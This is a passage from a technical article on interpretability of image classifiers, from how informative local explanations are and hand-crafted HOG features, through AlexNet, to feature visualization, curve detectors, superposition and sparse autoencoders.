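| The nearest input with another label | | all continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP values depend on the function's output far from $x_0$. But they depend on it mainly at mixtures of $x_0$ with other inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the function takes two features that are always equal in the real data. Mixing values from two data points produces unequal pairs, and changing the function's output on those pairs changes the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data. The same could happen with images, because photographs with pixels swapped in from other photographs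 are also unlike anything a classifier normally receives.

Günther and colleagues set up their framework for tabular data. The mathematics also applies to images, but they leave the implications for image classifiers to future work.

The definition is strict. Running a classifier on one more image reveals its output only for that image, and a rich class can still match coin flips everywhere else. By this measure, cutting the tag out of a horse photograph was uninformative, although it showed that the classifier needed the tag to recognise that horse. Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation only has to be about one decision. They reply that it is very hard to judge a method by isolated explanations, and that common methods all examine the function at other inputs anyway. Their reply is a good argument against relying on a heatmap to predict what the classifier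 will do with other photographs, but it is less convincing against a test that answers a narrow question about one photograph.

The measure also only classifies explanations as informative or not. Even a minute reduction in complexity counts as informative, so an explanation can pass the test without being useful. The results depend on what the person already knows. A network trained on photographs is not an arbitrary function, but nobody has precisely described the class of functions that such training produces.

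### Narrower questions and stronger assurances

If a person can state exactly what they want to know, they can often test the classifier directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test of whether an input has any effect within a distance $\delta$. It tries $n$ random values and reports an effect if the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The test never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the input, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

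$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the classifier detect an effect of one pixel with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that can all change at once, detecting an effect with a probability of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This kind of search would therefore take far too many runs for a watermark of a thousand pixels. But checking only whether the label changes when the watermark is removed takes two runs, one with the watermark and one without.

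The value of $L$ in this test is an assumption about how smooth the classifier is, and smoothness can also make gradients informative. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two images, then

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2.$$

If there is a limit on how fast a network's gradient can change, the gradient at one photograph limits what the score can be at others, and the limit is tighter for closer photographs. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this condition, because their gradients jump wherever two linear pieces meet. Günther and colleagues cite work in which networks with low curvature classified images accurately, so a network can be smooth without losing much accuracy, though this requires training a different network.

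Explanations can also come with guarantees. A gradient is informative for a much wider class of functions if it comes with a radius within which it changes slowly. The nearest image with a different label is informative because every closer image must have the original label. Most counterfactual software stops at a nearby image with a different label, which may not be the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

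The verified sets from FaVeX also describe a whole region, but they don't fit this framework well. The pixels in the explanation must keep their exact values, and if brightness varies continuously, a random image has zero probability of matching them. The proof would count as informative only if it also covered small changes to those pixels, which would give the verifier a larger region to check.

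Günther and colleagues suggest that a system's developers could publish such assurances with its explanations. They doubt that explanations without these assurances would be suitable under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. For a deep network, someone would still have to establish the radius or the smoothness bound, either by designing the network for it or by running a verifier.

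## From hand-crafted features to learned ones

The explanations discussed so far are mostly about pixels, but a person asking why a classifier labeled a photograph "elephant" would rather hear about edges, textures or parts of the animal. Until 2012, the best classifiers in the ImageNet competition started from features that engineers defined by hand, so anyone could look up what each one measured.

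### Computing a hand-crafted feature

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes an image by the directions of its edges. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, designed it to find people in photographs. Their standard window is 64 pixels wide and 128 high, and a classifier labels it as showing a person or not.

The computation starts with the change in brightness at each pixel. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness in column $x$ and row $y$, the software calculates

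$$g_x = I(x+1,y) - I(x-1,y), \qquad g_y = I(x,y+1) - I(x,y-1).$$

Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a coat, with a brightness of 60 to its left, 180 to its right, 100 above it and 150 below it. Then $g_x = 120$ and $g_y = 50$. The strength of the change is $\sqrt{120^2 + 50^2} = 130$, and its direction is about 23° from horizontal. The edge runs at right angles to this direction, so it is about 23° off vertical.

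The software then divides the window into 128 cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Each cell has nine totals, one for each 20° range of directions from 0° to 180°. The pixel on the coat adds its strength of 130 to the total for 20° to 40°, though many versions split this amount between neighbouring totals. Since the directions stop at 180°, a dark coat against a bright wall counts the same as a bright coat against a dark wall.

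Finally, the software groups the cells into blocks of 2 × 2, puts each block's 36 totals into a list $v$, and rescales the list:

$$v' = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the length of the list as a vector, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the total for 20° to 40° in one cell is 600 and the length is 4,000, the feature is 0.15. Doubling the contrast of the photograph would double both numbers, so the feature would still be 0.15. The blocks overlap, and the window fits 7 across and 15 down. That makes 105 blocks with 36 features each, or 3,780 features. Most cells belong to four blocks, so their totals appear four times with different scaling.

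A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of these features:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{3780} w_j h_j$$

If the score is positive, the answer is "person". People wrote the formula for every feature $h_j$, but training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$, so even this system is partly learned.

An engineer can give a fairly informative explanation of this system's score by sorting the terms $w_j h_j$ by size and reporting, for example, that near-vertical edges beside the left shoulder contributed most. ResNet-50's final layer is also a weighted sum, but nobody wrote down what its 2,048 terms measure.

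The engineer can also say what each step is for. Rescaling reduces the effect of lighting, and using totals for whole cells means that an arm can move slightly without changing the features much. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* reports tests of how each stage affected accuracy. Good results required measuring brightness changes at a fine scale, dividing directions finely but positions fairly coarsely, and rescaling in overlapping blocks.

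### From SIFT to AlexNet

A related method, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), describes a small patch of an image with 16 histograms of eight edge directions each, or 128 numbers. To classify whole photographs, engineers computed these descriptions for many patches, combined them into one long list for each photograph, and trained a simple classifier on the lists.

The best ImageNet entries in 2010 and 2011 used hand-crafted features. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2010 winner combined SIFT with local binary patterns, which record whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than it. The 2011 winner, a team from the Xerox Research Centre Europe, used a compressed list of such features with one linear classifier per label, and had a top-5 error of 25.8%. In 2012, the best entry based on hand-crafted features had an error of 26.2%, so this approach had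 stopped improving, although the competition had also changed some of the labels.

The 2012 winner was a deep convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained directly on pixel values. They resized and cropped the photographs and subtracted the average value from each pixel, but did no other preprocessing. The network had 60 million weights in eight layers, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

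A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced the error to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet reduced it to 15.3%. The rival entry also averaged several classifiers, but its error was 8 percentage points higher than that of a single AlexNet. Neither averaging nor extra data therefore explains most of the gap.

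Almost all competitors switched to deep networks within two years. Because of this switch, Birchfield thinks his earlier computer vision textbook, which took 12 years to write, was already somewhat obsolete when it came out in 2018.

The field had long resisted learned features partly because they offered little explanation. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They reply that learning scales better than programming by hand when a task involves combining many noisy cues. The ImageNet results support them on accuracy, but the reviewers were right that a trained network does not come with an explanation of how it works.

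### Why training produces features without names

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, which start as small random numbers. To see how such a filter becomes a feature, let $w$ be the list of its weights, $x_p$ the patch of pixels under the filter at position $p$, and $a_p$ the filter's response there. Leaving out some refinements, each training step changes the filter by

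$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_p}\, x_p$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If a stronger response at some position would have lowered the error, the derivative there is negative, and the step adds a little of that patch to the filter. If a stronger response would have raised the error, the step subtracts a little of the patch. The filter gradually comes to resemble the patches for which a strong response is useful. AlexNet's filters went through this process during about 90 passes over 1.2 million photographs.

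The training rule adjusts a filter based on image patches and their effect on the error, regardless of whether a person could name the feature the filter detects. A filter's usefulness also depends on the rest of the network, because the derivative of the error depends on the weights of all the later layers. As those weights change, the filter may become useful for something else.

The error does not even favour putting one nameable property in each neuron. Suppose that $t$ measures how clearly a trunk is visible and $e$ does the same for ears. One network has a neuron for each. Another has one neuron that outputs $t + e$ and one that outputs $t + 2e$. The next layer takes weighted sums, so it can recover both properties exactly:

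$$t = 2(t+e) - (t+2e), \qquad e = (t+2e) - (t+e)$$

The two networks can give the same scores for every photograph and therefore have the same error. A person could label the neurons in the first network "trunk" and "ears", but neither neuron in the second has a simple name.

Training can include pressures besides the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues penalised large weights and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step. Dropout makes each neuron useful in combination with many different sets of neurons, which discourages it from depending on a few particular ones. This may affect how the network divides properties among its neurons, but it does not reward a division that people would recognise.

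### Legible filters and illegible ones

The first layer is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels. Each of AlexNet's 96 filters can be printed as a small colour picture. Many show stripes with a particular direction and width, and others show coloured blobs. A striped filter responds to edges in its direction, so it measures something similar to a HOG total, though nobody programmed the network to detect edges.

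A filter in the second layer has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights, which apply to the responses of 48 first-layer filters. Printing it would take 48 small grids, each showing where a certain kind of stripe or blob raises or lowers the filter's response. Each third-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, which apply to the responses of all 256 second-layer filters. To interpret one, a person would need to know what those 256 filters respond to, and each of them depends on 48 first-layer filters.

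A person also cannot rewrite a later filter as one large picture of pixel weights. The network replaces negative responses with zero, and which responses it replaces depends on the photograph, so no single picture would be right for all photographs.

The last hidden layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network outputs 4,096 numbers for each photograph, and they searched for photographs with similar lists of numbers. The closest matches for a photograph of an elephant were photographs of other elephants in various poses, even though their pixels were quite different. The layer as a whole therefore represents something close to the kind of object. But the experiment does not show what any single number means, and researchers have had to develop separate methods to find that out.

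### How understandable were hand-crafted features?

Hand-crafted features still have a reputation for being understandable. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) cites their "mathematical interpretability" as an advantage and uses HOG to help interpret the output of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) combines hand-crafted features with a deep network and argues that the hand-crafted part remains interpretable.

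This is true of the formulas, but a person may understand how software computed 3,780 numbers without knowing what they reveal about a photograph. Larger images make this harder. Ahmed (2025), in *Topological Signatures vs. Gradient Histograms*, also calls HOG interpretable and applies it to photographs of the retina. At 224 × 224 pixels, HOG produces 26,244 numbers for each one. The most accurate classifier in the study used many decision trees to combine these numbers, and was right about 94% of the time on whether a patient had diabetic eye disease.

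Researchers could not always explain the mistakes of HOG-based systems either. One such system mistook a patch of sea water for a car. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) recall in *Visualizing Object Detection Features* that some researchers blamed the features for such failures, while others blamed the training photographs or the learning algorithm.

To find out, they turned HOG features back into images. No formula can do this exactly, since many images have the same HOG features. Searching directly for an image with the right features often got stuck on poor answers. Their best method instead used a paired dictionary, which matches small image patterns with their corresponding patterns of HOG features. An earlier version of the study, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012), describes learning about a thousand of these pairs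 from roughly a million examples.

To invert a list of features $y$, the software looks for a few dictionary entries that add up to it, and then adds up the matching image patterns with the same weights:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \|V\alpha - y\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \|\alpha\|_1 \le \lambda, \qquad \hat{x} = U\alpha^*$$

The columns of $V$ are the HOG patterns, the columns of $U$ are the image patterns, and $\alpha$ contains the weights. The limit $\lambda$ on their total size keeps most of them at zero. $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed image.

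The team applied this method to the most confident false alarms of a leading detector on PASCAL VOC 2007. The errors were baffling in the original pictures, where the detector had taken buses for chairs and cherries for people. But the reconstructions looked like real chairs and people, and the reconstruction of the sea water looked like a car. Vondrick and colleagues concluded in the earlier version that "the features are to blame", and that more data or a better learning algorithm probably would not remove these errors.

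A reconstruction is partly guesswork. HOG features contain no colour, but the dictionary often gave grass and sky their correct colours because it had learned which colours usually go with those patterns of edges. It could have made the sea water look more like a car in the same way. But the conclusion holds as long as one image of a car has nearly the same features as the water, because a classifier that receives only the features would then be unlikely to accept one image and reject the other. When the researchers computed HOG features from a reconstruction and inverted them again, the image lost only a little fine detail, which suggests that the match was close. A better classifier might still be able to use the remaining differences.

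Another reconstruction revealed a side effect of the rescaling step. The original photograph shows a man in a room too dark for people to make out the background, but in the reconstruction a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear behind him. It follows from the formula that rescaling amplifies weak edges in dark areas, which is meant to reduce the effect of lighting. It is hard to appreciate from the formula alone that this also adds clutter that can confuse a detector.

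### People reading HOG features

Vondrick and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise objects from HOG features. They used 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of 20 categories, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. They showed a picture of each window's features to three online workers who had passed a training course and a test. Some pictures were reconstructions, and others were glyphs, the standard diagrams of HOG features, which use short lines in each cell to show the strength of each edge direction.

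| Picture of the features | Viewers | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Paired-dictionary reconstruction | Online workers | 38.3% |
| Reconstruction by direct search | Online workers | 35.5% |
| Glyph | Online workers | 19.1% |
| Glyph | Doctoral students in computer vision | 23.3% |

The doctoral students knew how HOG works, but they recognised fewer than one object in four from the glyphs. Knowing the definition of every feature helped them only slightly. For bicycles, though, the glyphs worked better than the paired-dictionary reconstructions, probably because wheels produce a distinctive circle of edges.

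The higher score for reconstructions shows that the features contained more information than people could get from the glyphs. People still missed most of the objects, and the study does not show how much of this was due to the features and how much to imperfect reconstruction.

In a second experiment, people replaced the classifier. They looked at reconstructions of windows that the detector had scored highly and decided whether each window contained the object. About a fifth did. Each window's score was the average answer of 25 people. People did about as well as the detector on cars and slightly better on chairs. They did slightly worse at detecting people, perhaps because viewers easily imagine figures in abstract pictures. When they judged the original photographs of the chair windows instead, they were almost always right.

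Vondrick and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector was close to the limit HOG allows. The test was biased toward this conclusion, because it used only windows that the detector had already scored highly, and people had to work from reconstructions. But people's near-perfect results on the original photographs make it very likely that much of the problem lay in the features or their reconstruction rather than in the difficulty of the pictures.

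The same inversion method also works on learned features. From the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it produced blurry images with roughly the right shapes and colours. This kind of explanation therefore does not require features defined by a human-written formula.

### The long lists of 2012

The HOG classifier for people is also a flattering example of a hand-crafted system. AlexNet's closest rivals in 2012 used Fisher vectors, the kind of list that the horse classifier with the copyright tag also used. To make one, software sorts the descriptions of many image patches into clusters learned from data. It then records how far the patches in a photograph differ, on average, from each cluster's centre:

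$$G_k = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{\pi_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $x_t$ is the description of patch $t$, $T$ is the number of patches, and $\gamma_t(k)$ is the probability that patch $t$ belongs to cluster $k$. The cluster has centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, and contains a share $\pi_k$ of all patches. A second formula does the same for the variation around the centre.

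With 256 clusters, and SIFT descriptions shortened from 128 numbers to 64, the list has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. One entry might mean that the patches in cluster 137 are slightly above average on the 22nd number of the shortened description. That number is a mixture of edge totals, and nobody has named the cluster. A linear classifier for 1,000 labels needs about 33 million weights for these entries, more than ResNet-50 has in total. The engineers designed the formulas, but the entries' meaning came partly from training data, as it does in a deep network.

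### What learning removed

Systems built on hand-crafted features were therefore not reliably easier to understand than deep networks. But people know how a hand-crafted feature is defined and what it is for before the system runs, which is not true of learned features.

The definition of a hand-crafted feature lets engineers draw some conclusions without an experiment. A classifier that uses only HOG features computed from greyscale images can't be relying on the difference between a red and a green of equal brightness. Adding the same amount to every pixel can't affect it either, as long as every value stays between 0 and 255. For a learned feature, an engineer usually has to test the trained network to find out whether either is true. A known purpose also gives people a standard for judging a feature. A feature meant to ignore lighting is faulty if it changes with the lighting. When a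 learned feature changes with the lighting, that might be a fault or the reason training kept it.

People still design much of a deep network. They choose its architecture, its training data and the error it is trained to reduce. These choices can have purposes as clear as those behind HOG. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose convolution for its built-in assumptions about images. They also randomly varied the intensity and colour of the lighting in their training photographs, because lighting doesn't change what an object is. This lowered the top-1 error by more than 1 percentage point.

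Some design choices also guarantee that a network can't use certain features. BagNet-9 can't use the overall outline of a large object because it is limited to tiny patches of the image. But most choices only make a network more likely to learn some features than others. Randomly changing the lighting in training images tends to make a network less sensitive to lighting, whereas HOG's formula largely removes the effect of lighting.

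Design choices can also shape features in ways that nobody specified. AlexNet was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two and let them exchange information only at certain layers. After training, the first-layer filters on one card mostly did not respond to colour, while those on the other mostly did. The split produced this division in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

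## Finding and naming what a network has learned

Engineers can look up what a hand-crafted feature measures, but researchers have to find out by experiment what a learned feature measures. The experiments usually start with a single unit of the network, such as a neuron or one filter of a convolutional layer.

### Images that excite a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to record its response to each photograph in a collection and pick out the photographs with the strongest responses. A person then looks for what these photographs have in common, but they usually share several things. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responded most strongly to a set of photographs, many of which showed clocks. Judging by the photographs alone, the unit could have been detecting clocks, numerals or curved edges.

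A second method makes an image instead of searching for one. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimulus that makes a brain cell fire most, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). For an artificial network, a program can start from random pixels and repeat the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

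where $a(x)$ is the unit's response to the image $x$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $R(x)$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for images that look unnatural. The finished image is called a feature visualization. Without the penalty, the program tends to produce something like an adversarial pattern, which looks like noise to a person. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties to get more recognisable pictures. In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the pictures for GoogLeNet show edges in the first layers, followed by textures, patterns and parts of objects.

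These pictures are evidence of what makes a neuron respond, because the program keeps only changes that raise the response or lower the penalty. If the picture for the clock neuron has curves but no numerals, the neuron can respond strongly without numerals. But the picture shows only what produces an extreme response, and the neuron might respond weakly to something very different. Part of a picture's clarity may also come from the penalty.

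### Matching units to labelled concepts

Both methods leave it to a person to name the feature. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates this step. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, credit it as the first method for comparing how interpretable different networks are. It takes a network and a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of many concepts. For each unit, it measures how well the pixels where the unit responds strongly ($A$) match the pixels marked with a concept ($B$):

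$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a unit responds strongly at 800 pixels, people have marked 1,000 as "trunk", and 600 are in both groups. The overlap is the 600 shared pixels divided by the 1,200 in either group, which is 0.5. A unit gets the name of the concept it overlaps most, if that overlap is above a set threshold, and a network's score is the number of units with names. The unit here would be called "trunk" even though a quarter of the pixels it responds to are outside the area marked "trunk".

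The method can only find concepts that are in the labelled collection. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in GoogLeNet that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons probably help detect the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. The researchers had not expected such a feature and had to invent a name for it, "high-low frequency detector". They found it simple once they understood it, so a feature can be easy to understand even if no list of concepts includes it.

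### Ten neurons that detect curves

The clock neuron belongs to a group of ten neurons in an early layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Cammarata and colleagues argue that each of the ten detects curves of a particular orientation, and their evidence is probably the most thorough for any learned feature in an image network.

Feature visualization produced curves for all ten neurons, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded varied images. When they rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons, its response faded as the next neuron's rose. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which excited the clock neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs, although the drawings contained no clocks. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles produced weaker responses than smooth curves.

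Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. Almost all the patches with strong responses contained a suitable curve. But strong responses are very rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the patches with weak responses. Weighted by the size of the response, patches with clear or imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output.

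The researchers attribute the rest to misfires and to faint curves that the labeller missed. They support this with pictures of what activated the neuron in each patch, and many of these show curves. These pictures are weaker evidence than the drawn curves, because they come from the neurons of the previous layer, several of which are curve detectors themselves.

The connections between neurons provide separate evidence. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that link each of the ten neurons to simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each pair. If the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. If the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. Neurons in the next layer use the ten neurons' outputs to detect circles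 and spirals.

Researchers call such a group of connected features a circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account of this one by setting the weights of a small network by hand. They report that the artificial neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, over a range of sizes and orientations. Few explanations of a neural network have passed a test like this, which requires understanding the mechanism well enough to build it.

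The investigation also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" is a good description of the neuron's usual behavior but a poor guide to its exact output. The researchers expected the ten neurons to take a week but spent months on them, although they say they understood the basics at first glance.

### Neurons with several meanings

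Many neurons have no single description of this kind. Olah and colleagues found one in a later layer of GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produced images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so the neuron wasn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

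According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Polysemantic neurons, which have more than one meaning, also make circuits hard to trace. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and the weight doesn't show which of them matter.

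One reason neurons mix features is that training does not determine how features are divided among them. In the earlier example, two neurons output $t + e$ and $t + 2e$, so each mixes trunks and ears, although there are enough neurons to keep them apart. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which regularisation or noise during training produces such mixtures.

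Another cause is a shortage of neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in GoogLeNet that detects cars by matching windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually still distinguish them. A network can store more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations, which is called superposition.

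### Three features in two numbers

A small example shows how superposition can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: trunk, wheel and keyboard. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two:

$$d_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the strengths of the features, the two neurons output $h = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + x_3d_3$. The next layer recovers the strength of feature $i$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot h)$. Because $d_i \cdot d_j = \cos 120° = -0.5$ for any two different features, each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength, an effect called interference.

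| Present, at strength 1 | Neuron outputs | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | (0, 1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Trunk and wheel | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only a trunk present, the ReLU removes the interference and the readings are exactly right. With two features present, their readings are half as large as they should be, and with all three present, all three readings are zero. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first rises for wheels and falls for keyboards, while the second rises for trunks and falls for wheels and keyboards.

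Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half the images, the figure is 57%.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into five numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, though networks without the final ReLU never did this.

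Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the number of directions almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with much less interference than in the example. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks. They designed their data so that the features were separate and rare, and nobody knows how closely the contents of photographs resemble such data.

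### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, and Colin and colleagues both use a version called TopK. For a list of activations $h$, it computes

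$$f(h) = \mathrm{TopK}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = f(h)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula gives every dictionary entry a number, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. The second multiplies each remaining number by its entry's direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights to make $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. In most of the networks that Colin and colleagues studied, $h$ has 768 numbers per image patch, the dictionary has 7,680 entries and $K$ is 38, so about 0.5% of the entries are active for each patch.

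This can shorten an explanation a great deal. Suppose the network's final layer computes weighted sums of $h$. If $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, $f_i$ its activation, and $r = h - \hat{h}$ the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, the gap between two labels is

$$z_{\text{Indian}} - z_{\text{tusker}} = \sum_{i:\,f_i > 0} f_i\,(w_{\text{Indian}} - w_{\text{tusker}})\cdot d_i + (w_{\text{Indian}} - w_{\text{tusker}})\cdot r + \text{constant}$$

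The sum has at most $K$ terms, compared with 2,048 in the exact account of ResNet-50's last layer, and people might be able to name its terms. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives some reason to hope so. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of GoogLeNet and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

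The autoencoders that Colin and colleagues trained reproduced between 71% and 90% of the variation in the activations, depending on the network. The remaining 10% to 29%, which the term with $r$ accounts for, is unnamed. It could affect the gap between two labels disproportionately if the final layer's weights amplify it.

The dictionary also depends partly on chance. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, and counted an entry as stable if the second dictionary had a direction less than 60° away. This standard is lenient, although random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never meet it. For DINOv2, 84% of the entries were stable, but for CLIP only 50% were. A dictionary is therefore better understood as one workable way to rewrite the activations than as an inventory of the network's features.

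In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified model, an autoencoder generally can't recover the true features unless they are extremely rare. One of their examples uses the three directions above, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An autoencoder that is optimal in their model recovers 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the features entirely. Part of the loss happens before the autoencoder is applied. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same two neuron outputs, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out, so no method could use those outputs to distinguish the two cases.

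Bereska and colleagues use autoencoders to estimate how much superposition a layer has. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation, they calculate an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i},$$

and divide it by the number of neurons. Four equally active entries count as four features, but if one of the four has 97% of the activation, they count as only 1.2. One might expect networks hardened against adversarial examples, whose gradient maps tend to be cleaner, to have less superposition. In the experiments, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features on hard tasks or in small networks, but it could increase the number on easy tasks in networks with room to spare.

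Circuits may be hard to trace even with a good dictionary of features. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that superposition produces spurious weights between features, and that a complete analysis of a network may depend on whether researchers can ignore those weights.

### Testing whether people understand a feature

A direction that helps to reconstruct activations may still mean nothing to a person. In the best-known early test of this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly excited a unit and images that barely excited it, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. They tested 80 units in each of nine networks and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret.

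Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this task. They repeated it for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, evidently because they could rule out the image that resembled the barely exciting ones. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but measured from the new baselines, the transformer is ahead by about 26 points to 23. The difference is small either way, but raw scores from this task clearly can't be compared across networks.

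Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without answers to choose from, and used dictionary entries instead of neurons. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were vision foundation models, which are large image networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. All four were about the size of ViT-B.

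The researchers chose 559 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they selected the three features in each network that contributed most to the label the network gave it. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded.

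In the pointing task, people clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The score depends on the value of the heatmap at the click. If a share $p$ of the map's pixels have a value no higher than that, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the map's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

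A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5.

In the describing task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a version of CLIP to measure how well each description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most, and called this score plausibility. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

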